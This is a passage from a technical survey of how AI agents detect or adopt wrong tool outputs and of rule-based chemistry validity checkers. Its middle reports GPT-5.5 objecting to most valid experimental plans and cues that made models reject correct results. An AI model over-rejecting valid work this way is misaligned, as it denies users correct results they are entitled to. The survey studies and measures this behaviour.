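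| Fatal fault | Experts missed | Models missed, on average | DeepSeek V4 Flash missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal too weak against the noise | 3.7% | 65.1% | 37.0% |
| Temperature outside the working range | 7.4% | 56.0% | 33.3% |
| Accuracy that the method can't reach | 0.0% | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Sampling too slow | 1.5% | 46.8% | 26.9% |
| Clinically unsafe procedure | 3.0% | 46.0% | 24.2% |
| Sensor bandwidth too narrow | 5.2% | 42.2% | 25.6% |
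| Digital conversion too coarse | 7.4% | 39.0% | 7.4% |
| Delay too long | 0.0% | 36.3% | 14.8% |
| Too little capacity for the data | 7.4% | 36.0% | 18.5% |
| Sensor on the wrong part of the body | 0.0% | 25.0% | 10.5% |
| Power budget exceeded | 7.4% | 24.1% | 7.4% |
| Material that blocks the signal | 0.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| All fatal faults | 3.5% | 41.6% | 20.2% |

Models nearly always noticed when a material would block the signal, but on average they missed about two thirds of the cases where the signal was too weak to detect. People without specialist training missed 49.1% of all fatal faults, more than the average model, so noticing these faults often takes knowledge well beyond common sense.

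Liu, Gu and colleagues attribute the misses to "scaffold bias", the tendency of a model to treat a plan as valid because it looks complete and expert. In one missed case, the plan used three radar units to measure a person's breathing and heart rate from 1.5 metres away. It named the equipment, the filters, the statistical tests and the medical reference devices. It also placed a 5 mm plate between the radar and the person. The word "metal" appeared only in the equipment list, so a reader had to connect two parts of the plan to see that the plate would block the radar signal from reaching the person's chest.

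Another plan whose fault went unnoticed compared a blood-pressure sensor with readings from a catheter in the arteries of 20 healthy volunteers, with some data collected during gentle cycling. The fault is ethical and clinical rather than physical, so the overall miss rate doesn't only count missed physical impossibilities.

The main evidence for scaffold bias is that models did worse on faults that require a reader to combine several parts of a plan. Before testing the models, the researchers ranked the 12 faults by how implicit they were. They report that experts outperformed models by an average of 49.6 percentage points on the six most implicit faults and 24.2 points on the other six. The 49.6 figure doesn't quite match their own results, in which the six largest gaps average 48.0 points. The 24.2 figure is exactly the average of the six smallest gaps, so the six faults ranked most implicit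 would have to be the six with the largest gaps, which would be a remarkable match for a ranking made in advance.

Even if the pattern holds, it shows only that models have trouble combining information. A direct test of whether a professional appearance misleads them would put the same fault into a polished plan and a bare one.

A model can also miss few faults by objecting to nearly everything. GPT-5.5, with the same voting method, missed only 16.2% of the fatal faults but labeled 54.6% of all the plans correctly, slightly less than the 55.2% it would have got right by labeling every plan fatal. Its miss rate and accuracy imply that it recognized at most 57 of the 232 valid plans and wrongly objected to at least three quarters of them.

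The published false-alarm rate is much lower, at 20.85% of valid plans across all models and prompts. But that is hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures, which imply an average false-alarm rate of at least 40% for the voting method alone. It is worth measuring this rate again before choosing a model to check experimental plans.

### Wrong counts in descriptions of molecules

Models can also miss relations that take only counting to check. *MOLERR2FIX* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) collected model-written descriptions of 525 molecules, in which chemists marked 1,193 errors. Other models then received each flawed description with the molecule's structure, written as a string of characters, and had to name which of six kinds of error the description contained.

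The researchers scored detection with F1, which combines the share of real errors that a model finds with the share of its reported errors that are real. Grok-3 did best, with 66.6 out of 100, and GPT-4o scored 51.0. But GPT-4o scored only 12.7 on counting errors, such as the wrong number of components or the wrong chain length, and 7.9 on numbering errors, where the description attaches a group to the wrong position. These errors were among the rarer ones, which makes low scores more likely, but they are still very low for faults that a chemist can verify by counting.

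Wu and colleagues conclude that models detect flaws that stand out in the language and miss those that depend on number or position. They suggest that training text contains little about rules such as how to number the atoms in fused rings. The models tested are now old. All the descriptions contained errors, so the test doesn't show how often a model would object to a correct one.

Models were also much better at finding errors than at fixing them. When the researchers showed o4-mini, a reasoning model, which passage was wrong, GPT-4o judged its corrections acceptable for fewer than 4% of the counting and numbering errors. An agent that correctly rejects an atom count may therefore replace it with another wrong one, unless it runs a program to count the atoms.

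### Knowing a limit and applying it

A model may miss an impossible value because it doesn't know the limit, or because it knows the limit but doesn't use it. A second task in the study of experimental plans helps to separate these explanations. The researchers told the models that a plan had a fatal fault and asked which of the 12 kinds it was.

Once it knew there was a fault and had a list of 12 to choose from, DeepSeek V4 Flash named the right kind for 72.4% of the faults it had detected unaided and 53.9% of those it had missed. This shows that the model could often recognise the relevant limit, but the list was a strong hint, and the model might not have thought of the limit without it.

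The difference was larger for Claude Opus 4.7, which named the right fault in 72.9% of the fatal plans when it was told each contained one, but in only 49.1% when it first had to detect the fault. Both figures come from runs that included the rule-checking report. Testing how well a model explains known faults will therefore overstate how many faults it would find in use.

For 41 of the 76 faults that DeepSeek V4 Flash missed, the model's explanation never mentioned the broken constraint. For the other 35, it mentioned the problem but treated it as less serious, for example by calling a sampling rate that was too low "suboptimal". More knowledge of physics might not help in either group. In the first, the model needs a prompt to check the constraint, and in the second, it needs to stop classing a broken physical limit as a minor issue.

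Tool use adds another obstacle because the agent has to trust its own finding over a value it requested. In the reasoning traces from the code-executor test, models worked out the right number and then reported the wrong one. For three of the models, Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just after the first code output. Given one correct and one corrupted output, each classifier identified the corrupted one at least 99% of the time, even though these models adopted between 20% and 55% of the wrong numbers.

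Something in the models therefore differed between correct and corrupted outputs, but not necessarily because the models judged the numbers to be wrong. The corrupted outputs may have shared other features, such as unexpected minus signs or extra decimal places, and a classifier can use a feature that doesn't affect the model's answer.

All this evidence bears only indirectly on scientific tools. The studies of experimental plans and molecules asked models to look for errors in text, whereas an agent in the middle of a task gets no such instruction. The negative powers were impossible values from a real tool, but they broke an elementary rule. Zhu and colleagues' simulated tools, with faults such as a negative number of items in stock, are closest to what a working agent faces, and agents seldom recovered from those faults. In a more direct test, a simulator would return a yield of 130% or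 a temperature below absolute zero. The test would compare how often an agent objects to such a value during a task with how often it objects when asked whether the value is possible.

### Values that only look impossible

Such a test would also need correct values that look impossible, such as a negative energy barrier for a chemical reaction. The barrier is the energy that the reacting molecules need to reach the transition state, the highest-energy point on the path between two stable arrangements. An agent might assume that a barrier must be positive and reject a negative one as a sign error.

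In an SN2 reaction, one atom or group attaches to a carbon atom while another leaves from the opposite side. In a gas-phase reaction where the incoming particle is an ion, the ion and the molecule attract each other before they react and form a loosely bound pair with less energy than they had apart. The transition state has more energy than this pair, but it can still have less than the separated reactants.

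Suppose, for illustration, that the separated reactants have an energy of 0, the bound pair −60 and the transition state −20 kilojoules per mole. The barrier then depends on the starting point:

$$E_{\text{transition}} - E_{\text{separated}} = -20 - 0 = -20$$

$$E_{\text{transition}} - E_{\text{pair}} = -20 - (-60) = +40$$

Both numbers are correct. A rule that rejects every negative barrier would discard the first, and the agent might change it to +20, which is wrong from either starting point. A better rule would require a positive barrier only when the calculation starts from the bound pair. To apply this rule, the agent needs the tool to return the starting point along with the number.

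## Making the agent itself more careful: prompts, labels and training

Several research groups have tried to make agents less likely to accept wrong values by changing the agent rather than its tools. The easiest change is to add a sentence to the prompt. Labeling tool outputs takes more work because someone has to produce the labels, and retraining a model requires access to its weights. A useful change has to make the agent accept fewer wrong outputs without making it reject correct ones.

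### Warning the model

In 2024, Sun and colleagues tried three cues with their broken calculator. The first was a disclaimer that the tool "can sometimes give incorrect answers", with a request to verify the output. The second added a confidence score from 0 to 1 to this disclaimer. The third was a checklist for whether the sign, magnitude, last digit and all other digits were correct. The table shows the percentage of equations that each model answered correctly when it also reasoned step by step.

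| Model | No cue | Disclaimer | Confidence score | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 81 | 79 | 80 |
| GPT-4 | 86 | 89 | 89 | 91 |
| Command-R | 29 | 42 | 44 | 47 |
| Command-R+ | 60 | 84 | 82 | 76 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 93 | 95 | 95 | 90 |

The paper puts the disclaimer's benefit at up to 30 points, though GPT-3.5 gained 35 here. GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5 had little room to improve.

The confidence score and the checklist both relied on information that a real user wouldn't have. The researchers calculated the score by comparing the wrong result with the correct one, and the checklist matched the ways they had broken the calculator. Neither did consistently better than the disclaimer, so the models seem to have benefited mainly from being told that the tool could be wrong.

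The cues helped less when half of the calculator's results were correct and the models only had to accept or reject them. With step-by-step reasoning, the disclaimer lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 70% to 67%, and the checklist lowered Gemini-1.5's from 95% to 89%. Part of the gain on wrong results therefore came from the models rejecting more results overall, including correct ones.

### Three ways to handle a conflict

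Yang and colleagues tested more specific instructions on six of their newer models, all small or medium-sized. Each instruction covered what to do about a suspicious return:

- **Compare:** compare the return with prior knowledge and the requirements of the task, and base the answer on that comparison.
- **Verify:** if the return conflicts with prior knowledge or the task, make one substantially different check for independent evidence.
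- **Disclose:** if the evidence is inconsistent, tell the user about the competing claims and explain which one the answer uses.

The first number in each cell below is accuracy with correct returns, and the second is the adoption rate with corrupted ones, both in percent.

| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2 / 75.4 | 90.9 / 67.6 | 94.2 / 70.0 | 93.3 / 72.0 |
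| Sub-agent | 68.1 / 39.0 | 63.7 / 29.3 | 69.9 / 35.2 | 66.4 / 38.0 |
| Code executor | 99.8 / 40.2 | 100.0 / 31.2 | 99.9 / 30.4 | 99.9 / 38.6 |

Verify offers the best balance, because it reduced adoption with all three tools and didn't lower accuracy when the tools returned correct results. Even with Verify, agents still adopted 30% of the wrong numbers and 70% of the wrong search answers. Disclose had little effect on adoption, but the adoption rate is a poor measure of its benefit, because an agent that reports a wrong value with a clear warning still counts as adopting it, even though the user is better off with the warning.

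Nearly all of the drop in accuracy from the Compare instruction in the search test came from Qwen3-30B. Its accuracy with correct results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%, while the average for the other five models changed by only 0.1 points. With corrupted results, Qwen3-30B received the planted answer in 90% of runs without the instruction but in only 49% with it. It probably answered many questions from memory instead of searching, which is a bad policy for a model that gets 42% right without a tool.

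A change in how often agents search can also make an instruction look better than it is. GPT-5.4-mini's adoption rate fell from 72.0% to 56.1% with Compare, but the model also received planted answers on many more questions. On questions where it received them both with and without the instruction, adoption fell only from 70.2% to 67.1%. When Yang and colleagues compared only such questions for all six models, Compare reduced search adoption by 5.3 points and Verify by 4.0, so the choice between them matters less than the table suggests.

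Verify also had little chance to work in the search test, because further searches returned the planted answer too. It would probably help more if only one source were wrong, since in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang and colleagues found that agents partly recovered once they received correct evidence.

### Why asking for a check may change nothing

Kraishan added one line to the prompt of the two Claude Haiku 4.5 models, asking them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Across 480 trials with this line, the models detected silent faults 59.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% without it. Recovery and false alarms didn't change either.

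Kraishan's explanation is that Sun and colleagues' models judged one output on request, whereas these agents had to notice a problem while carrying out a plan. The tasks also differ in whether the model has anything to compare the result with. A model can work out a sum itself, but an agent that requests a share price may have no reason to expect 150 rather than 200, so it could follow the instruction faithfully and find nothing wrong.

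Yang and colleagues' results fit this second explanation, because the instructions helped most where a model was likely to know the answer or be able to calculate it. Verify reduced the adoption of wrong sums from 21.6% to 8.0%, but of wrong powers only from 44.7% to 41.3%. Compare reduced the adoption of wrong search answers from 72.6% to 60.0% for facts that never change, and from 80.3% to 76.0% for facts that change quickly.

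The wording may matter too. Verify gave the agent instructions for handling a conflict, while Kraishan's line called only for a brief check. Kraishan's basic prompt also included an instruction to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which may have made the agent less likely to stop at an odd value. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Kraishan presents the result as one prompt tested on two related models, so it doesn't rule out prompting.

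Verify is worth including because it adds only a sentence to the prompt and perhaps an extra call. But it won't help an agent catch a wrong solubility prediction that the model can't check.

### Labels on tool returns

If the agent can't judge a value itself, the tool's provider could attach a label showing how far to trust the value. Yang and colleagues added labels to corrupted search results and told the same six models to consider them. Some labels named a source (Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit or X), and others gave a reliability of 0.10, 0.50, 0.95, High or Low.

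The Low label had the largest effect, reducing the average rate at which models adopted wrong answers from 75.4% to 70.3%. With the High label, the rate was 74.9%. All six models adopted fewer wrong answers with Low than with High, so they responded to the label, but only slightly. Rates varied even less between source names, from 71.1% for X to 72.4% for Wikipedia. Without the instruction to consider the labels, no label had a statistically significant effect.

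A reliability of 0.10 should have mattered much more if the models had read it as the probability that a result was correct. On average, these six models answer 52.7% of the questions correctly without searching. When such a model and a search result disagree and exactly one is right, the earlier formula puts the probability that it is the search result at

$$\frac{0.10 \times (1-0.527)}{0.10 \times (1-0.527) + 0.527 \times (1-0.10)} \approx 0.09$$

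A model that believed the label would therefore usually keep its own answer, if it had one, but the adoption rate with this label was 71.5%.

Part of the reason may be that all the results carried the same label and supported the same wrong answer. The label didn't help the model choose between them, and the prompt required an answer. If the model had no relevant knowledge, an unreliable result could still be its best guess. The models also had no information about how the score was determined.

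The experiment attached labels only to corrupted results, so it doesn't show how many correct answers an agent would lose if a provider wrongly labeled them Low. Labels are also useful only if someone knows when the tool is likely to fail. The provider of a specialist predictor might know this from the predictor's validity domain, but no one can label faults they haven't anticipated.

### Training on corrupted search results

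Training could in principle teach a model when to resist a tool, without anyone having to label each return. Yang and colleagues tried three common methods on search:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples of good runs.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the model pairs of responses to the same situation and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other.
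- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers used a version called GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question.

They ran supervised fine-tuning twice, once with 194 successful runs on correct search results and once with 64 more runs in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a corrupted result. DPO used 327 pairs in which resisting was the preferred response. GRPO used 452 questions, each with correct and corrupted results, and rewarded only correct answers.

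For each method, the table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy when tool results were correct, then in the adoption rate when they were corrupted. A good method would leave the first number near zero and make the second strongly negative.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct results | −1.2 / −1.2 | −11.0 / +12.1 | −7.2 / −6.1 |
| Fine-tuning with resistance added | −2.2 / −4.5 | −8.9 / +9.7 | −3.6 / +4.4 |
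| DPO | −1.7 / −4.8 | −0.7 / −1.4 | −0.2 / −1.1 |
| GRPO | −0.7 / −2.5 | +0.2 / +2.4 | 0.0 / +0.8 |

Only DPO reduced adoption in all three models, but in two of them the reduction was small enough to be due to chance. GRPO preserved accuracy but had little other effect. Both kinds of fine-tuning made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures.

The fine-tuning examples all came from Qwen3-30B, which may explain why it lost less accuracy than the other models, which were trained to imitate its runs. In most of the corrupted examples used for GRPO, the search results didn't contain the correct answer, so the model could earn a reward only if it already knew the answer.

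The training runs were also small, and the measurements vary with the test conditions. Before any training, GPT-OSS-20B had an adoption rate of 68.8% in this experiment and 81.4% in the main search test, which used live searches. That gap is larger than any training effect in the table. Training on a few hundred examples didn't fix the problem, but a laboratory that trains on far more data might do better.

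A fourth method, distillation, failed, but a test that only counted adopted answers would have missed this. In distillation, a smaller model learns to match a teacher model's word probabilities on answers that the smaller model writes. Yang and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma-4-12B this way, with different proportions of corrupted results. The version with the most corrupted results adopted the planted answer in about 74 runs, compared with 284 before training. This drop occurred because the model used search less successfully after training, and so received the planted answer in only 91 of 418 runs, compared with 359 before. When it did receive the answer, its adoption rate rose from 79.1% to 81.3%, and its accuracy with correct results fell from 93.1% to 58.6%.

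### Training for loud faults

Training on faults with an error message has produced much larger gains. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, took runs from ToolBench, a public collection of tool-use tasks, and inserted failures such as timeouts and malformed outputs. GPT-5 then wrote suitable recovery steps, such as retrying, correcting the call, switching tools or stopping. This produced more than 50,000 training runs. The researchers fine-tuned models on them with an extra term for the recovery steps:

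$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on successful runs. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ is the same loss computed only on the text after a recovery marker, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$.

When the trained agent's call fails, software also finds the most similar of about 55 stored failures and gives the agent the matching recovery action. With both the training and the stored examples, Gemma-3-12B recovered from 89.68% of failures, up from 23.75% for the untrained model (the abstract also gives the higher figure as 89.86%). Without the stored examples, the trained model recovered from only 61.4%, so they account for a large share of the gain. The full system also took more steps, about 3.2 per task compared with 2.1.

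These figures may partly reflect how well the trained model imitates GPT-5's style of recovery, because GPT-5 simulated the tools, wrote the recovery steps for training and graded the results against guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. The paper also reports results for failures unlike the stored ones, but most of those figures are identical to those for the main benchmark, so it's unclear how well the method generalises.

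Even if the gains hold up, they are in recovering from reported errors, not in noticing silent ones. Vuddanti and colleagues use software that matches an error message to a stored failure and retrieves a response. When a solubility predictor returns −3.2 instead of −5.2, there is no error message to match, so recovery never starts. In Kraishan's runs, untrained agents already noticed 91.3% of loud faults, so they mostly lacked a good next step. With a silent fault, an agent has to notice the wrong value before a good next step can help.

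### Reading and steering the model's internal activity

Yang and colleagues' classifiers picked out corrupted code outputs at least 99% of the time. They were linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. The researchers used only runs in which the model went on to accept the output, whether it was correct or corrupted.

The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a probe scores a random corrupted output above a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B, 0.997 for Qwen3-30B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B. The researchers tested each probe on problems left out of its training, so it couldn't have memorized which ones had corrupted outputs.

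The probes may still have detected traces of the corruption procedure rather than a belief that the numbers were false. For example, the sum of two numbers with three decimal places has at most three decimal places, but multiplying it by a factor such as 1.0737 usually adds more. The two groups of runs also contained different mixtures of problems, because models adopted wrong logarithms more often than wrong sums. A better test would apply the same probes to other kinds of errors, such as a changed digit or a real bug in the code.

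The researchers then tried to change the models' behaviour by **steering**, which means adding a fixed pattern to the activations while the model runs. They averaged the difference between activations after corrupted and correct outputs on 200 problems, which gave a direction $v$ of length 1. If $g$ is the average distance between the two groups along $v$, steering changes an activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g\, v$$

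A positive strength $\alpha$ pushes the model toward its usual state after a corrupted output, and a negative one pushes it the other way. If the direction represented suspicion, a positive push should make the model trust the executor less. The results below are percentages of 100 new problems.

| Model | Strength $\alpha$ | Accuracy, correct outputs | Adoption rate, corrupted outputs | Accuracy, corrupted outputs | No usable answer, corrupted outputs |
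|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0 | 100 | 58 | 23 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.25 | 100 | 45 | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B | +1 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 38 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.5 | not measured | 29 | 36 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0 | 100 | 28 | 17 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.25 | 99 | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 100 | 46 | 28 | 23 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.25 | 99 | 42 | 29 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1 | 87 | 31 | 27 | 41 |

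With a gentle push, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer wrong numbers, gave more right answers and did no worse when the tool outputs were correct. But the gain in right answers was only 6 in 100, and it came from the best of several settings. With the push at full strength, the model adopted almost no wrong numbers because it could hardly solve the problems, even with correct outputs.

For GPT-OSS-20B, adoption fell from 46% to 31%, but runs without a usable answer rose from 23% to 41%, so steering mostly replaced wrong answers with none. Gemma-4-31B's results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the direction represents suspicion. Steering it toward the corrupted state lowered its accuracy with corrupted outputs, while steering it the opposite way raised that accuracy from 17% to 36%.

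## Building rule-based validity checks for predictor outputs

Prompts, labels and training all leave the model to judge a suspicious value. A developer can instead put a checker, a program that applies fixed rules, between the predictor and the agent. If an output breaks a rule, the checker can withhold it and send the agent an error message. Agents notice faults far more often when they come with an error message, so a checker should help even an agent that knows little chemistry.

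The checker needs both the arguments and the return value of the call, because many rules compare the two. When a value breaks a rule, the checker can block it and send the agent only an error naming the rule, pass it on with a warning, or start a second calculation and hold the value until that finishes. Blocking suits rules that no correct value can break, and the other two responses suit rules with known exceptions.

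### The order of the rules

The rules that are easiest to check and have the fewest exceptions come first, and later rules depend on them. For example, a program can't balance energies until they are all in the same unit.

| Layer | Example of a breach | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Format and units | An energy without a unit | Block |
| 2. Hard bounds | A mole fraction of 1.3 | Block |
| 3. Conservation | A product with more nitrogen than went in | Block for atoms and charge, second calculation for energy |
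| 4. Consistency between fields | A density that doesn't fit the crystal's dimensions | Flag, or block if the return describes the wrong substance |
| 5. Independent method | Two methods that differ by more than their combined error | Flag, and show both values |

**Format and units.** The checker converts every quantity to one set of units and blocks any value whose unit is missing. It shouldn't guess the unit, because a wrong guess could go undetected. A reaction energy of 10 could be in kilojoules or kilocalories per mole, which differ by a factor of about 4.2, and either value would be plausible enough to pass the later rules.

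**Hard bounds.** A mole fraction, the share of a mixture's molecules that belong to one component, must lie between 0 and 1. An absolute temperature must be above 0, and a predicted yield can't exceed 100%. The checker needs a small tolerance for rounding, so that a mole fraction of 1.0000001 passes. It should never move a bad value to the nearest limit, because reporting a yield of 130% as 100% makes an obvious error look like a perfect reaction. A chemist can measure a yield of 104% if the product is still wet with solvent, so the checker should flag a measured yield above 100% rather than reject it.

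**Conservation.** Let $a_{ie}$ be the number of atoms of element $e$ in substance $i$, $z_i$ its charge, and $\nu_i$ the number of molecules of it that the reaction produces (negative if the reaction consumes them). Then

$$\sum_i \nu_i\, a_{ie} = 0 \;\text{ for every element } e, \qquad \sum_i \nu_i\, z_i = 0$$

Many reaction predictors return only the main product. For example, acetic acid and ethanol react to form ethyl acetate and water, but a predictor may return only the ethyl acetate, leaving out two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. The checker should therefore allow missing atoms, but if the inputs list every reagent, it should block any product containing atoms that the inputs didn't supply.

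A rule that energy must stay constant works for a simulation of an isolated system, but not for one that a simulated heat bath keeps at a fixed temperature. A more general test is that free-energy changes around a closed cycle must sum to zero. If a predictor gives +12, −5 and −4 kilojoules per mole for A to B, B to C and C back to A, the sum is +3, so at least one of the values is off, though the sum doesn't show which. If the sum differs from zero by more than the predictor's usual error, the checker should recalculate all three values with another method.

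**Consistency between fields.** A crystal consists of a repeating box called the unit cell. If the cell has volume $V$ in cubic ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre) and contains $Z$ formula units of molar mass $M$, its density in grams per cubic centimetre is

$$\rho = \frac{Z M}{0.6022\, V}$$

The unit cell of table salt is a cube with 5.64 Å edges that contains four formula units of 58.44 grams per mole, which gives a density of 2.16 g/cm³. If a tool returned that density with an edge of 6.54 Å, neither number would look odd, but they couldn't both be right, because an edge of 6.54 Å implies a density of 1.39 g/cm³.

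This layer also checks whether the output describes the substance in the call, which would have caught the wrong formula in Crucible. It can also check the input against the predictor's validity domain, such as the solubility predictor's 500-dalton limit.

Checking a prediction against a second, independent method uses more resources than the other layers of checks, so it is usually done only for flagged or important values. The second method should share as little as possible with the first, since two predictors trained on the same data may make the same mistake.

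### Valence and aromaticity in RDKit

Many programs use the sanitisation step in RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit, to decide whether a molecule is chemically valid. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) describes this step as a test of whether the software can draw the molecule as a structure in which every atom has a proper set of bonds and electrons. The step processes valence, aromaticity, charge-related hydrogens and several other properties.

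Valence is the number of bonds an atom forms. A neutral carbon atom forms four, so a molecule with a five-bonded carbon fails the valence check. Aromatic rings, such as benzene, share electrons around the ring, and the software must be able to redraw them with alternating single and double bonds. This step can fail on a real molecule because of notation alone. For example, if the text description of pyrrole, a five-membered ring, omits the hydrogen on the nitrogen, RDKit can't place the double bonds. The checks should block the molecule in both cases, because no later program can use it as written. The error message should name the atom or ring so that the agent can correct a typing mistake.

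Sanitisation checks which atoms are bonded, not where they are in space. A benzene ring folded in half would pass, and so would a valid molecule that isn't the one the agent asked about.

### PoseBusters and the shape of a docked molecule

Drug designers want to know the pose of a small molecule (the ligand) in a protein, meaning its position and shape there. Docking programs predict the pose from a known protein structure, while newer co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, predict the structures of the protein and ligand together.

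Buttenschoen and colleagues wrote a Python package, also called PoseBusters, that applies 18 tests to a pose. It first loads the molecule with sanitisation turned off, so that it can examine a bad one, and then runs sanitisation as a test. Next it compares the molecule with the intended ligand: the formula, the bonds and the handedness of the atoms must match. The remaining tests concern geometry, and these are the main ones:

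| Test | A pose passes if |
|---|---|
| Bond lengths and angles | They are above 0.75 times the lower limit and below 1.25 times the upper limit for that molecule |
| Flat aromatic rings | Every ring atom is within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Flat carbon double bonds | The two carbons and their four neighbours are within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Clashes inside the ligand | Unbonded atoms are more than 0.8 times their lower distance limit apart |
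| Strain energy | The energy is at most 100 times the average of 50 relaxed shapes of the same molecule |
| Distance to the protein | Each pair of atoms is further apart than 0.75 times the sum of their radii |
| Overlap with the protein | Less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume lies inside the protein |

RDKit calculates the distance limits from the molecule's bonds. The paper's text gives a 30% tolerance for clashes inside the ligand, which would mean a setting of 0.7 instead of 0.8. Builders should therefore check the setting in the version they install.

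The distance test uses van der Waals radii, which describe how much room an atom takes up when it isn't bonded to its neighbour. Carbon's radius is about 1.7 Å, so the radii of two carbon atoms add up to 3.4 Å. A carbon atom in the ligand must be more than 75% of that distance, or 2.55 Å, from any carbon atom in the protein.

Buttenschoen and colleagues set these thresholds by checking that ligands from crystal structures pass. An earlier study had limited the strain ratio to 7, which 95% of crystal ligands satisfy. Buttenschoen and colleagues chose 100, which rejected only one structure from each of their two test sets. The looser limit avoids false alarms but lets through ligands with a good deal of strain.

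When a pose fails, the checker should usually block it and run a second calculation, because software can often repair it. Energy minimisation moves the ligand's atoms to relieve strain and clashes. In one example, it flattened the rings, shortened an overlong bond and reduced the pose's distance from the crystal structure from 2.0 to 1.1 Å. The checker should record the repair, since a repaired pose can still be in the wrong place.

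### How often predicted poses fail

The usual measure of accuracy is the typical distance between predicted and experimental atom positions, the root-mean-square deviation or RMSD. Convention counts an RMSD of up to 2 Å as correct. In 2023, Buttenschoen and colleagues showed how much this measure had missed. The table gives their results on 85 well-known complexes, most of which the learned methods had seen in training:

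| Method | Type | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock | Learned | 72% | 47% |
| Gold | Classical | 67% | 64% |
| TankBind | Learned | 59% | 5.9% |
| AutoDock Vina | Classical | 58% | 56% |
| Uni-Mol | Learned | 45% | 12% |

DiffDock ranked first when poses were judged only by distance, but third when they also had to be physically possible. The scores of classical docking programs fell only slightly because these programs mostly rotate bonds and penalise clashes, so they rarely distort a molecule.

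Current co-folding models do better, but by how much depends on what counts as a failure. *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 produced no valid structure in five attempts for 26% of 66 targets from CASP15, a public structure-prediction contest. The test checks the whole complex, including for overlaps between protein chains. *Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (2025) gives AlphaFold 3 validity scores of 0.62 and 0.48 on two other test sets.

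Failures are less common under the PoseBusters tests, which check the ligand, and when the model gets more attempts. Broster, Popovic and colleagues examined 13,396 sets of 25 poses from seven co-folding models in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026) and found that 6.2% of the sets contained no valid pose. In *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026), 89% to 92% of complexes passed when each model had five attempts, and the most common fault was atoms that should lie flat but didn't.

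A few models now score almost as well when their poses must also pass validity checks. *Pearl* (2025) reports that its co-folding model, also called Pearl, placed the ligand within 2 Å of the correct pose in 85.9% of cases on a recent benchmark, and in 85.2% when the pose also had to be valid. AlphaFold 3 scored 74.4% on the stricter measure. All of these figures use the best of five poses, which an agent can't identify without knowing the correct one.

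### Charge and distance checks for crystals

For inorganic crystals, a common check is whether the charges can add up to zero. It uses oxidation states, the charges atoms would have if every bond transferred its electrons completely. In Mastej, Detrattanawichai and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical filters for ultra-high-throughput materials screening and generation*, the checker is SMACT, an open-source package that works from the formula alone. For a compound with $x_i$ atoms of element $i$, it tries every combination of known oxidation states $q_i$ and looks for one that satisfies

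$$\sum_i x_i q_i = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (\chi_i - \chi_j)(q_i - q_j) \le 0 \;\text{ for all } i, j$$

Here $\chi$ is electronegativity, or how strongly an element attracts electrons. The second condition means the element with the stronger pull can't have the more positive charge. Mg₂O fails because two magnesium atoms at +2 and one oxygen atom at −2 leave a net charge of +2.

The method assigns a single oxidation state to each element, so it cannot balance the charges in magnetite, Fe₃O₄. The four oxygen atoms contribute −8, so each of the three iron atoms would need +8/3, which is not an allowed state. Magnetite actually has one iron atom at +2 and two at +3. *Adaptable Method for Crystal Design across Diverse Constraints and Objectives* (2024) avoids the problem by assigning a state to each atom.

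Magnetite is one of many exceptions. *LeMat-GenBench* (2025), a benchmark for crystal generators, reports that SMACT accepted only about 83% of the structures in a large crystal database. Alloys, compounds with mixed oxidation states, and compounds of elements such as the rare earths were especially likely to fail. A revised check accepted 94.3%. *Open Materials Generation with Stochastic Interpolants* (2025) found that changing the software version shifted SMACT's results by several percent, so a developer should keep to one version and record it with each result.

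Mastej and colleagues found that 94.6% of a reference set of known materials passed both conditions when alloys were allowed. Six crystal generators scored between 90.8% and 95.6%, so the check hardly distinguishes their output from the reference set. A user can make the check stricter by allowing only common oxidation states, but at the strictest setting, the share of reported perovskites (a large family of crystals) that passed fell from 90.7% to 34.9%. A charge failure should therefore flag the crystal, or at most trigger a second calculation of its stability.

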